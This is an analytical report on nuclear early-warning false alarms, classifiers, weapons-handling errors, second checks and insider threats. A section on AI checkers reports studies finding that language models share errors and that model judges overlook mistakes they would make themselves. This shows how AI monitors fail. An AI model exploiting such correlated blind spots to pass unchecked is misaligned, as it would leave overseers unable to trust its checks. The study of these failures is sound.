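A classifier might also have recognised the falling rocket body that a coastal radar mistook for a missile in October 1979, but research on space debris suggests that this is difficult. *Machine learning-based classification for Single Photon Space Debris Light Curves* (2024) reports tests of software that identifies objects in orbit from changes in their brightness. One of the better classifiers was about 90% accurate on families of objects, but it tended to mistake Atlas Centaur rocket bodies for Russian navigation satellites,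 probably because their signals look alike.

In other cases the objects really were rockets. In 1995 Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket resembled a submarine missile, and a classifier trained on missile tracks might well have labelled it the same way. The crews lacked the launch notice rather than a better analysis of the radar data. The Soviet training launches of March 1980 were missiles, and officers had to work out whether they were an attack. Agahi objects more generally that software may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

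### How often an alarm would be real

Attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that a detector judges N events a year and wrongly raises an alarm for a fraction f of them. Let q be the chance of an attack in a given year and d the chance that the detector catches it. On average, the detector then raises N × f false alarms and q × d true ones a year, so:

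**Share of alarms that are real = (q × d) ÷ (q × d + N × f)**

Suppose a detector assesses 2,000 events a year, catches every attack and raises one false alarm per 1,000 events. The number of events and the false alarm rate are close to the American record of 1979 and 1980. Nobody knows the true chance of an attack, but if it were one in 1,000 a year, the detector would raise an average of two false alarms and 0.001 true ones a year. About one alarm in 2,000 would be real.

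If a second sensor has the same error rate and works independently of the first, and an alarm counts only when both raise it, a false alarm occurs once in a million events. That is 0.002 false alarms a year, or one every 500 years, and about one third of alarms are then real. This is why the United States requires both heat and radar signals.

| Illustration | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
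|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 2 | 0.05% |
| One sensor that catches only 90% of attacks | 2 | 0.045% |
| One sensor, with a filter that removes 80% of false alarms | 0.4 | 0.25% |
| Two independent sensors | 0.002 | 33% |
| Two sensors, where the second repeats one in 100 of the first's errors | 0.02 | 5% |

In this example, a filter as good as the one in the Space Force's trial makes an alarm five times as credible, while an independent second sensor makes it more than 600 times as credible. A classifier working alone would have to cut false alarms a thousandfold to match the second sensor. The last row shows how much of the second sensor's benefit depends on the two sensors not failing together. Requiring both sensors to agree also means missing more attacks, because two sensors that each catch 95% of attacks will both catch only about 90%.

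Classifiers in published research have error rates much higher than these. In the space debris study, four classifiers had false-positive rates between about 4% and 7% on one task. Identifying debris is a different problem from warning of an attack, but with 2,000 events a year, even the lowest rate would produce about 70 false alarms.

The chance of attack also varies with politics. Suppose it rises to one in 100 during a single tense week. About a fifth of the alarms from the same lone sensor, still judging about 38 events a week, would then be real. Officers would have good reason to take the same readings more seriously, so they would also find a false alarm most convincing in a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

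### Training without real attacks

Engineers can train a classifier to detect missiles largely on real recordings, because states test their missiles and fire conventional ones in war. They can't do the same for a classifier that recognises nuclear attacks, because no state has ever fired nuclear missiles at another. Hruby and Miller point out that even for launches, engineers may have to add simulated data for new or rarely tested missiles, using physical models of how rockets burn. Failures of the warning system itself are also rare, so engineers would have to simulate those too.

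Researchers have long used simulation in this work. *Using a Kernel Adatron for Object Classification with RCS Data* (2010), a study supported by the US Army's missile command, trained and tested a classifier on simulated radar cross-sections, which describe how strongly an object reflects radar. Physics limits how wrong such a simulation can be about a single object. Simulating a nuclear attack also requires assumptions about an enemy's plans, such as how many missiles they would fire, from where and in what order.

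A classifier trained on simulated attacks learns to recognise the kinds of attack that planners imagined. The test scenario behind the false alarm of November 1979 simulated a mass attack, so a classifier trained on similar scenarios could have found it an excellent match. The same classifier might have classified a warning of only five missiles as a false alarm, as Petrov did, but it would also have been likely to misclassify a real attack that began with five.

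Hruby and Miller call it "brittle failure" when an AI system suddenly breaks down in a situation for which it has no rule or training. The Federation of American Scientists calls a difference between training data and real conditions "distribution shift." In missile warning, an adversary can cause such a shift. Northrop's Stengel told Defense News that his company would have to add foreign countries' new or modified weapons to the training data. A state could prevent this by keeping a new missile secret until a war.

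The sensors change as well. In September 2026 the Space Force retired the last two satellites of a series first launched in 1970, as Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, and it is preparing to field a new generation. Space Operations Command accepted new ground software in September 2025 that is meant to process data from the existing infrared satellites and from new ones in several kinds of orbit. A satellite in a low orbit moves quickly over the Earth and records a missile's exhaust against a constantly changing background, so engineers can't assume a classifier trained on data from a high, nearly stationary satellite will work as well on data from a low one.

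The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has invited proposals for a software system that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and issue "confidence-scored alerts", according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). These alerts could go to analysts or start automated processes. The project covers missile and space threats in general, and the published description doesn't give it a role in nuclear warning.

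A high score can mislead even when the classifier works as designed. Suppose engineers train one on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and it gives a new event a score of 99.9%. If the score is accurate for that mixture, an attack is 999 times as likely as a harmless event to produce such data. But in the first illustration above, harmless events outnumber attacks by two million to one, so the chance that this event is an attack is about 999 in two million, or 0.05% again. Engineers could correct the score if they knew the real rate of attacks, but they would have to guess it.

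Unfamiliar inputs are a separate problem. A classifier with only two categories has to assign every event to one of them, and it may give a high score to something unlike anything in its training data. Engineers can add a third category, "unfamiliar", but they can test it only on the unfamiliar events they think of. Lin adds that people can recognise a bad output only if they can check it against the truth. The final proof of an attack warning is whether the warheads land, which comes too late for a launch under attack.

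### More data and less time

Advocates of AI in early warning point first to the operators' workload. Stengel says that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so better satellites make the work harder unless something filters their output. Software also doesn't get tired during a night shift. If the filter performs as well in service as it did in the trial, operators will have five times as long for each false track that remains. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) also presents AI as a remedy for information overload. Both companies sell such systems, but Sodders's figures support their claims about the size of the problem.

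The independent analysts Depp and Scharre (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that properly implemented AI could lower nuclear risk by improving early warning and detection. Shanahan is wary of AI in nuclear command overall, but he also lists better early warning among its possible stabilising effects. A classifier that removes clutter well would let engineers use fainter signals and so detect some launches earlier. Software could also compare more sensors at once than a person can. The Defense Innovation Unit wants results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* argues that faster processing of satellite and radar data could leave leaders more time to decide, which is the benefit most relevant to a president.

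The argument about workload is the strongest, provided that operators can still see what the filter rejects. It is also the easiest to test, since later data usually show whether a track was a missile. DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission* reports that one missile-warning operator consistently beat an automated reporting task, but a military publicity story about one outstanding operator is little evidence of how tired or average ones perform. The Federation's memo recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and on data like those it would process in service.

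Combining more sensors is riskier because, if one model merges the heat and radar data into a single score, officers lose the two separate results that made an alarm so much more credible in the example. Shanahan warns that AI can give leaders false confidence in their information, and that an error in one model can spread through connected systems. Engineers could reduce this danger by training a separate classifier for each type of sensor and giving officers both results along with the direct readings. Even then, the classifiers might make the same mistakes if engineers trained both on the same simulated attacks.

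An article in War on the Rocks proposes judging a nuclear command system by the likelihood of an accidental launch with a given mix of AI and other components, much as regulators of civil nuclear power set limits on the calculated risk of an accident. Engineers could then compare a learned filter with the rules it replaces. But direct testing can't establish such low error rates. To show with 95% confidence that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm per million events, testers would need about three million events without a single false alarm. At 6,500 events a month, that would take 38 years, and the sensors, the missiles and probably the software would change long before then. Engineers would have to rely partly on simulation and on calculations that assume the components fail independently.

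Using machine learning to detect launches faster can't add much to the roughly 23 minutes available for a decision, because a satellite already detects a launch within about a minute. A faster classifier also wouldn't have shortened the alarm of 3 June 1980, when officers kept conferring after NORAD had rejected the data. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop feared that rapid AI analysis would put pressure on leaders to decide sooner. Participants also noted that governments can gain time by other means. Lin gives the example of a country that gives up its silo-based missiles, so it no longer has to launch them on warning to avoid losing them.

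## Handling mistakes and what a second check catches

Two sensors protect against false warnings only if they don't fail together, and the same is true of two people checking a weapon. Crews that store, move and maintain nuclear weapons follow procedures in which several people verify the same facts, so a serious handling mistake usually means that a series of checks has failed.

### From Minot to Barksdale, August 2007

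In 2007 the US Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Crews at Minot replaced the nuclear warheads with inert payloads, and B-52 bombers then flew the missiles south on two pylons, one under each wing, that held six missiles each. One bomber flew with nuclear warheads in all six missiles on one of its pylons. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, dates the flight to 30 August in its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008). *Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons and Mistaken Shipment of Classified Missile Components* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012), a study for the Air Force's Air University, gives 31 August.

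The error began when staff at Minot swapped one of the two scheduled pylons for another whose limited-life parts were closer to expiry. They changed the movement plan but not the internal documents that crews worked from every day, so the crew that collected the missiles took the originally scheduled pylon, which still had its warheads. Spencer and colleagues found that the airmen had stopped using the published maintenance schedule and relied on one inexperienced colleague to convey complex information on a PowerPoint slide.

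Live and inert missiles look alike. To tell them apart, someone has to look through a small window in each missile for markings on the payload. Until at least 1992, the Air Force banned storing the two kinds together, but by 2007 Minot kept them in the same building, so preventing a mix-up depended on other safeguards.

| Safeguard | What should have happened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Visible marking | In earlier practice, signs on several sides of an inert pylon and orange cones around it | Minot had reduced this to a sheet of paper. The live pylon had no such sign, and nobody took the absence as a warning. |
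| Storage crew | Verify every weapon in the building before any other work, which takes about 45 minutes | The crew didn't do this properly, and the towing crew was already hooking up a trailer. |
| Towing crew | Verify the payloads | It didn't check. |
| Security checkpoint | Notice nuclear weapons leaving the storage area | Everyone presumed that the missiles were inert, so nobody checked. |
| Aircraft crew chief | Verify the payloads before accepting them | He signed without checking. He had no training in nuclear weapons. |
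| Loading crew | Check the status of each missile after loading | This step had disappeared from its checklist at some point in the previous ten years. |
| Aircrew | Have two navigators check every missile | One navigator looked at one missile, on the inert pylon. |

At Barksdale the bomber stood unguarded for nine hours. The crew that came to tow the missiles into storage then followed its checklist, looked through the window in each missile and found the warheads.

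The two accounts disagree about whether the crew chief had to check the payload. The Defense Science Board lists the check among his duties and notes that a single checklist covered these missiles whatever they carried. Spencer and colleagues report that no technical order required him to check, because everyone expected a non-nuclear flight. If they are right, the check applied only when people already believed the missiles were nuclear, so it could not have caught this mistake.

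The checklists also included an unclear instruction to "verify which payload is installed". When the board interviewed other crews, some did not think this meant physically looking. Crews used to sign for each weapon by serial number at every handover. The Air Force still did this for ICBM warheads, which routinely leave the base, but had dropped it for bomber weapons. The board recommended bringing it back.

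The crew at Barksdale presumably expected inert missiles, as the crews at Minot had, but it found the warheads because it looked at every missile. The people at Minot had relied on paperwork or assumed that someone else had looked.

The shortcuts had accumulated over years. Bases were supposed to send changes in nuclear procedures to headquarters for review, but Spencer and colleagues found that they rarely did. Inspectors missed the changes, perhaps because an inspection could involve preparing only one aircraft. The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates appointed in June 2008, reported that focus, expertise and discipline had seriously eroded in the Air Force's nuclear work. That explanation is plausible but hard to test because, as Spencer and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can go back and see whether different decisions would have changed the outcome.

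### Missile parts shipped to Taiwan

The task force was also responding to a second mistake, in which the Air Force's supply system sent Taiwan four nose-cone assemblies for Minuteman III missiles instead of helicopter batteries. The assemblies were classified but contained no nuclear material.

Spencer and colleagues trace the error to a computer program that automatically redistributed spare parts between Air Force bases twice a year. In February 2005 it calculated that F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming needed eleven of the assemblies and had one, so it ordered ten more. Four days after they arrived, a manager who had been in the job for three months decided that the base had too many and told the base to send four to a warehouse at Hill Air Force Base in Utah.

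Staff at F.E. Warren put the shipping documents inside the container, as the rules required for classified items, but did not mark the stock number on the outside. Staff at Hill never opened the container or returned the signed receipt, and nobody at F.E. Warren asked for the receipt. Warehouse workers later tried to scan the barcode, but the scan failed. They knew the hazard class of the contents, so they picked a stock number that matched it, but that number belonged to a helicopter battery. In June 2006 the warehouse used the container to fill part of a Taiwanese order for 135 batteries.

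Taiwan noticed the error in January 2007, but the American government acknowledged it only after fourteen months and repeated requests. Taiwan's complaint was a good check because Taiwan could see what was in the box and had no reason to trust the American records, but American officials wasted it by not listening.

### India's accidental launch into Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 an Indian Air Force unit accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew about 124 kilometres through Pakistani airspace in less than four minutes and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. Pakistan's military said the missile was unarmed. It damaged property but killed nobody.

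India's defence ministry first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August, after an inquiry, the Indian Air Force blamed three officers for departing from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them. When one challenged his dismissal in court, the government reportedly argued that crews had left the missiles' combat connectors plugged in, and that officers who knew this did not stop the launch. If so, a second person was present and knew about the connectors but did not intervene.

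India made no public statement until 11 March, and Pakistan complained that India had not immediately told it about the accident. Pakistani officers tracking the missile could not see what it carried. The launch was probably easier to interpret as an accident because it happened in peacetime and involved one missile. In a crisis, the same mistake could have led to inadvertent escalation.

### Cheating and sleeping in the missile force

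American ICBM crews consist of two officers who spend 24-hour shifts in an underground launch centre. One may sleep while the other keeps watch, as long as the blast door is shut. In 2013 the Air Force acknowledged that officers had twice that year left the door open while a crewmate slept. In July 2008 three missile officers at Minot fell asleep while responsible for classified launch-code components, although the codes were out of date and the components were in a locked container.

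A larger scandal followed in January 2014, when investigators looking into drug use found that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been texting each other the answers to monthly proficiency tests. The Air Force suspended 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers for cheating or knowing about it. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores in deciding promotions, so officers felt they needed 100%. When the Air Force retested the whole missile force, about 95% passed. Most of the officers therefore probably knew their job, but commanders could no longer judge an officer's knowledge from a perfect score.

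In *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High*, the political economist Dumas (2001) had already described the conditions behind such lapses. Guarding weapons and watching screens is mostly boring, so attention drifts and people find ways to amuse themselves. At an American nerve-gas depot in the 1970s, guards reportedly raced their vehicles about three times a night, and arsonists burned down an old railway station on the site while the night shift played poker. A lapse usually does no harm because nothing is happening at the time, but nobody can know in advance when something will happen.

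Routine lets a bored person keep doing the right thing without thinking, but it causes errors when the situation changes. Dumas describes a British pilot who had flown training missions for eight years. During an exercise over West Germany in the 1980s, he forgot that this time his missiles were live and shot down a British Jaguar. The crews at Minot likewise treated live weapons as the usual inert load.

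Isolation adds stress. Dumas cites 1960s experiments in which small isolated groups became withdrawn and territorial, and found the conditions highly stressful after about three weeks. These findings apply better to submarine crews, who are at sea for weeks or months, than to missile crews, who go home after a day. Dumas also describes how subordinates remove problems from reports to their superiors, which is close to what the Malmstrom officers did with their test scores.

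These examples show that boredom and routine can cause serious mistakes, but not how often, and Dumas does not compare error rates between dull and varied work. He still makes sensible suggestions. People in monotonous jobs would have shorter shifts and more varied tasks, and would do exercises in which they succeed only if they abandon their first idea of what is happening. At Minot, such an exercise might have involved hiding a dummy that looked live among the inert missiles.

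### How dependence weakens a second check

Engineers who assess the safety of civil nuclear power plants have formulas for estimating how much a second check helps. Swain and Guttmann published the standard ones in 1983 in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. For each of five levels of dependence, the handbook gives a formula for the chance that the second person errs after the first has erred. In these formulas, k is the second person's error rate when nothing else influences it. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces the formulas, and the table applies them to two people who each err once in 100 times.

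| Dependence | Chance that the second errs once the first has | With k = 0.01 | Chance that both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

All five are versions of one formula:

**Chance that the second errs once the first has = a + (1 − a) × k**

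Here a is the degree of dependence, which can be 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One way to read a is as the fraction of cases in which the second person repeats the first one's failure. In the rest, the second person works independently. Someone who checks a column of figures by adding it again in the same direction has a fairly high a, and adding it in the opposite direction lowers a.

The formula shows that making a checker more independent often reduces joint errors more than making them more careful. Under moderate dependence, a second person who becomes ten times as careful, with k falling from 0.01 to 0.001, reduces the chance of a joint error by only about 5%. Going from moderate to low dependence reduces it by about 60%.

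According to the Defense Science Board, four groups at Minot should have verified the payloads: the storage crew, the towing crew, the crew chief and the aircrew. If each group missed a live warhead once in 100 times, independently of the others, all four would miss it once in 100 million times. Applying the formula to each check in turn gives about one in 29,000 with moderate dependence and one in 780 with high dependence. Nobody knows the true error rates, but they were probably worse than one in 100 once crews had got used to skipping steps. The independent figure was never realistic, because the belief that the missiles were inert affected all four checks.

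The five levels are rough. Analysts choose among them by considering how close two tasks are in time, place and function. Yang and Park point out that the values of a have no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but engineers have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

Yang and Park tried to measure dependence between errors by having student operators start up a simulated reactor. They took pairs of actions and looked at how often a student who failed the first also failed the second. The estimates for eight pairs ranged from about 20% to 100%, and most were well above the handbook's moderate level of 14%. However, each estimate rests on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and every listed pair had at least one joint failure, which pushes the estimates up. The experiment also measured one person doing two tasks,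 not one person checking another. The study shows that analysts can measure dependence, but a weapons unit could not use its figures.

### Sagan's case against extra guards, and the replies

The formulas assume that adding a second person leaves the first one's error rate unchanged. On that assumption, even a highly dependent check looks better than none, since the chance of a joint error in the table never exceeds 0.01. Sagan challenged this kind of assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Officials and experts had called for more guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he argued that extra guards could make a facility less secure in three ways.

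The first is common-mode error, where an added component creates a new way for the whole system to fail. For example, a new guard might be a malicious insider. Suppose that each guard independently fails to stop an attack one time in ten and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster himself. The chance of failure is then about 10% with one guard, 1.2% with two and 0.4% with three. A fourth guard raises it very slightly, and a fifth raises it to 0.5%, because each of them adds more risk than he removes.

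Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people work less carefully because they expect others to catch their mistakes. By the handbook's formulas, two independent checkers do worse than one careful person with a 1% error rate only if shirking raises each checker's error rate above 10%. With high dependence, which can occur when the two people are similar, an increase from 1% to about 2% each is enough.

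The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. A commander who trusts four later checks might allow live and inert missiles in the same building.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that it is wrong to treat guards as technical components that do not affect each other's performance. He added that the problem arises almost everywhere managers decide how many people to assign to safety-critical work, which would include weapons handling. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, disagreed. He thought redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security and recommended a risk-informed approach instead. In this approach, an analyst estimates how likely and how damaging different attacks are, then chooses measures that reduce the total risk, whether or not they involve more guards.

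A later simulation supported part of Sagan's argument. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) modelled the effect of adding guards to a simple security system. Extra guards could make the system less secure because of common-mode error, and shirking made this effect worse. Overcompensation did not cause extra guards to reduce security. The simulation shows that Sagan's mechanism is coherent, but because the model was built from his hypotheses, it cannot show how strong the effects are at a real base.

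The record at Minot is consistent with shirking, though nobody measured whether crews would have looked harder if they had been the only check. It also supports redundancy, since one more check, at Barksdale, found the warheads. Whether more checks help is also a question for inspections. Kristensen, in *Defense Science Board*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that three and a half years after the flight, the board recommended fewer inspections of nuclear bomber and missile units. The cheating at Malmstrom, which came to light later, supports some caution about constant testing, because it shows that people may learn to satisfy the test rather than do the job well.

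### A second person, an AI checker and two copies of one model

An AI checker should also be judged by how much its errors depend on those of the people it checks. Software does not get bored and has no career reason to report good news. If it examines different evidence, it may be much more independent of a tired airman than a second tired airman would be. But if it reads the same outdated work document as the crew, it will approve the wrong pylon every time.

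| Second check | What it shares with the first | Likely dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Another person on the same crew | Training, documents, habits, expectations and often fatigue | Moderate to high, unless the person looks at the weapon separately |
| AI component with its own camera or sensor | Perhaps the records that engineers used to train or configure it | Possibly low, but unmeasured for weapons handling |
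| AI component that reads the crew's documents | Any error in those documents | Complete for those errors, low for slips in following the documents |
| Second copy of the same AI model, given the same input | Everything except random variation in its output | Complete or close to it |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. There is evidence for the last row from language models, and some organisations already use one model to check another's work.

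*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Guessing at random among the wrong answers would have produced agreement rates of 33% and 13%. Two closely related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. The rate was above 99% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

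Using models from different companies helped only a little. On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by only about two percentage points, and more accurate models agreed on more of their errors even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both give the right answer to a wrongly marked question will appear to share an error. More accurate models should do this more often.

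A system that compares two models can raise an alarm only when they disagree, so it matters how often they agree on wrong answers. But Kim and colleagues' measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes this by taking all the comparisons in which at least one model is wrong and counting the share in which both give the same wrong answer. On a set of difficult science questions, this share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four pairs of models. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore have missed about one in fifty of the cases with an error for the best pair, and nearly half for the worst. Some pairs are independent enough, but a buyer has to measure them to find out which.

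Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

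Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. A language model that checks staff plans drafted by a related model could therefore miss errors that it would have made itself.

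These results weaken the assumption that two different products are two independent checks, though they come from exam questions and are not direct evidence about image recognition or sensor software. A person can also start to defer to the AI checker, and then the two are no longer independent even if they examine different evidence.

### Where automated tracking would have helped

Automated tracking could probably have stopped the Minot flight without machine learning. The procedures already called for a sheet for each pylon that listed its missiles and warheads by serial number. A scanner at the storage building could have detected that the pylon on the trailer was not the one in the changed movement plan. The pylon's sheet would have shown that its missiles still had their warheads. A program could have found the discrepancy even earlier by comparing the changed movement plan with the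 unchanged work documents. Image recognition might add a useful check if a camera photographed the payload through each missile's window, which would also catch mistakes in the records.

The scanner would have to block the trailer, not just display a warning, because crews at Minot had learned to save time by skipping steps and might have learned to dismiss alarms too.

In the Taiwan case, automation was part of the problem. A program had ordered ten parts that a manager soon judged unneeded, and a barcode scanner later failed without stopping the process. A better system would have blocked storage of any container it could not identify and automatically followed up on the missing receipt. Machine learning could have made things worse. A model asked to fill in a missing stock number from the hazard class might well have chosen a common item such as a battery, as the warehouse workers did,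 and its guess would have looked like an ordinary entry in the database.

Tracking would have done little to prevent the Indian launch, because the crew knew where the missile was. If the reports about the connectors are right, a simple interlock that prevented a launch during maintenance would have been more useful. India could also have used an automatic system to notify Pakistan of the accident, though officials would need to trust it not to send false notices.

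At Malmstrom, software could have searched the test results for improbable runs of perfect scores. But commanders had asked for perfect scores and might not have wanted to investigate them. Cameras or door sensors could have detected a crew that left the blast door open while someone slept. But they would not make a 24-hour shift less boring, and automating more of the crew's routine tasks would leave the officers with even less to keep them alert.

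## Insider sabotage and unauthorised use

Checklists and second signatures work best when everyone wants to avoid mistakes. An insider who intends harm may know which checks colleagues skip. They could steal, spy, sabotage equipment or try to launch a weapon, though some of these acts are far better documented than others.

| Act | What an insider would do | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Take a weapon or nuclear material | Several thefts of nuclear material; no publicly known theft of a complete weapon |
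| Espionage | Give codes, war plans or designs to another state | Many confessions and convictions, some of them in missile and submarine forces |
| Sabotage | Damage a weapon, a sensor or a communication link | A few well-documented cases, at power plants |
| Unauthorised launch | Fire a weapon without a lawful order | No publicly known case |

Bunn and Sagan report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, nobody had noticed the material was missing, so Bunn and Sagan suspect insiders there too. Stolen material is dangerous mainly because someone might build a weapon from it. The other three acts bear directly on nuclear command.

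### Spies in the missile and submarine forces

Christopher Cooke, the deputy commander of a Titan missile crew in Kansas, began telephoning and visiting the Soviet embassy in Washington in late 1980. According to DHRA, a Pentagon personnel agency that summarises espionage cases, he approached the Soviets on his own initiative and seriously compromised American missile capabilities. The Christian Science Monitor's *No spy charge to be filed in missile data transfer* (1981) reported that his disclosures forced changes to the Titans' targets and codes.

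The authorities seem to have caught him by luck. ClearanceJobs, a trade site for people with security clearances, reports that his car broke down and a call from the embassy to his parents' house then made the FBI suspicious. Air Force investigators suspected a larger spy ring and wanted above all to learn what he had given away, so they told him he would not face prosecution if he disclosed everything. They had no authority to promise this. In *Cooke v. Orser*, the United States Court of Military Appeals describes repeated misunderstandings about the offer between the investigators and the chief lawyer of Strategic Air Command (SAC). In February 1982 the court ruled two to one that the Air Force could not court-martial him, and he resigned.

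DHRA says nobody fully established Cooke's motives. He may have wanted Soviet contacts for academic research, and he had applied at least twice for a job with the CIA.

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s because he wanted money. After he left the Navy, he continued through a friend and members of his family until the FBI arrested him in 1985. His former wife had known about the spying for years before she reported it.

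DHRA's summaries for 1981 and 1982 include three other servicemen in sensitive posts who contacted the Soviets. Michael Murphy, a seaman on a missile submarine, telephoned them to propose a deal. Brian Horton, who worked in a nuclear strike planning branch, offered information on the American nuclear war plan. Brian Slavens, a Marine who had deserted his sentry post at an undersea weapons unit in Alaska, walked into the Soviet embassy and offered to describe the base. Investigators found no sign that any of the three had handed over secrets. Like Cooke, all three had approached the Soviets themselves, so warning staff about foreign recruiters would not have stopped them.

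### Sabotage at Koeberg and Doel

Koeberg and Doel are civilian power plants, not parts of a command system. In December 1982, Rodney Wilkinson planted bombs at Koeberg in South Africa, where he worked, for the armed wing of the African National Congress, which was fighting apartheid. The plant was still under construction, and its reactors had not started up. Bunn and Sagan describe an insider who detonated explosives directly on the steel head of a reactor's pressure vessel. They think the aim was to send a message to management, not to spread radioactivity. The African National Congress claimed responsibility for the Koeberg bombing, so the message there was more likely meant for the government.

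On 5 August 2014, someone at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium drained the steam turbine's lubricating oil by manually opening a valve meant to empty it quickly in a fire. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* reported that about 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes and that repairs would cost an estimated 30 million euros. The damage was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the reactor shut down automatically. Investigators considered terrorism, but according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*, they gave up after seven years without an answer.

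Sabotage at Doel put the reactor out of action for months without anyone needing to get near it. An insider might similarly disable a warning radar through its cooling or power supply, but incidents at two power plants don't show how often anyone tries this.

### RAND's 62 insider crimes

Because there were so few nuclear cases, *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), a RAND report for the US Department of Energy, studied crimes in other industries. It started with 97 crimes but dropped 22, mostly because the public record was too thin or the crime remained unsolved, and 13 more because the victims would not cooperate. The remaining 62 included thefts from banks, museums and armoured-car companies.

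Money was the main motive in every group. It motivated 85% of the insiders who worked with outsiders, 92% of those who conspired with other insiders, and 12 of the 18 who acted alone. Of the other six, two were angry with their employer, two were emotionally disturbed and two had unusual private reasons. One of the last two was a museum's former chief of security, who stole paintings and may have planned to "recover" them and become a hero.

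The choice of cases explains much of this result. Theft, robbery and embezzlement made up 54 of the 62 crimes, and people usually steal for money. Only three were vandalism, the category closest to sabotage. Hoffman and colleagues warn that their sample is not representative and cannot be used to predict who will become dangerous. They also note that none of the victims had security comparable to a nuclear facility's.

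The findings on how insiders committed the crimes are probably more useful. Only 29% of the crimes involved careful planning, and most insiders exploited weak security, above all poor supervision. Guards committed 41% of the crimes at guarded sites.

Motives for spying also change over time. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019) cites a Pentagon study of American spies in which 74% of the 1980s group spied for money alone, compared with 7% of the 1990 to 2007 group, 57% of whom acted from divided loyalties. Checking bank accounts would therefore have been a good way to look for spies in the 1980s but a poor one twenty years later.

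### Coded locks and where they were missing

By 1961 the United States kept many nuclear weapons ready for use within minutes, some of them with allied forces. *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a report by the American weapons laboratory Sandia Corporation, considers who might deliberately detonate a weapon without permission. A crew might act on bad local information or mistake a nearby nuclear accident for an attack. The report also lists enemy saboteurs, people with psychosis, and anyone who seized weapons stationed with allies.

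The safeguards then in use included the two-person rule, seals on critical switches and authentication by more than one person. Sandia's engineers thought these worked well against accidents but not necessarily against someone who wanted an explosion. They recommended installing coded switches inside the warhead and having a distant authority control them, which is the idea behind the permissive action link (PAL). They also warned that an enemy or a traitor might use such switches to disable much of the arsenal.

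President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links (PALs), for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. Other forces got them later or not at all. American missile submarines could fire without a code from outside until 1997, because the Navy feared that a submarine might not receive the code in a war. Until then, the safeguard against a rogue launch at sea was that several crew members would have had to cooperate. Britain's air-dropped nuclear bombs, the last of which the air force retired in 1998, never had coded locks.

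A coded lock does not prevent an unauthorised launch if the crew knows the code. Bruce Blair, who served on a Minuteman crew in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the codes that unlocked its Minuteman missiles for launch to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. He remembered checking that the panel showed zeros. In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that it had never used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. The Air Force had an interest in denying the story, and its denial would still be true if crews had known some other code. Public documents have not settled the dispute.

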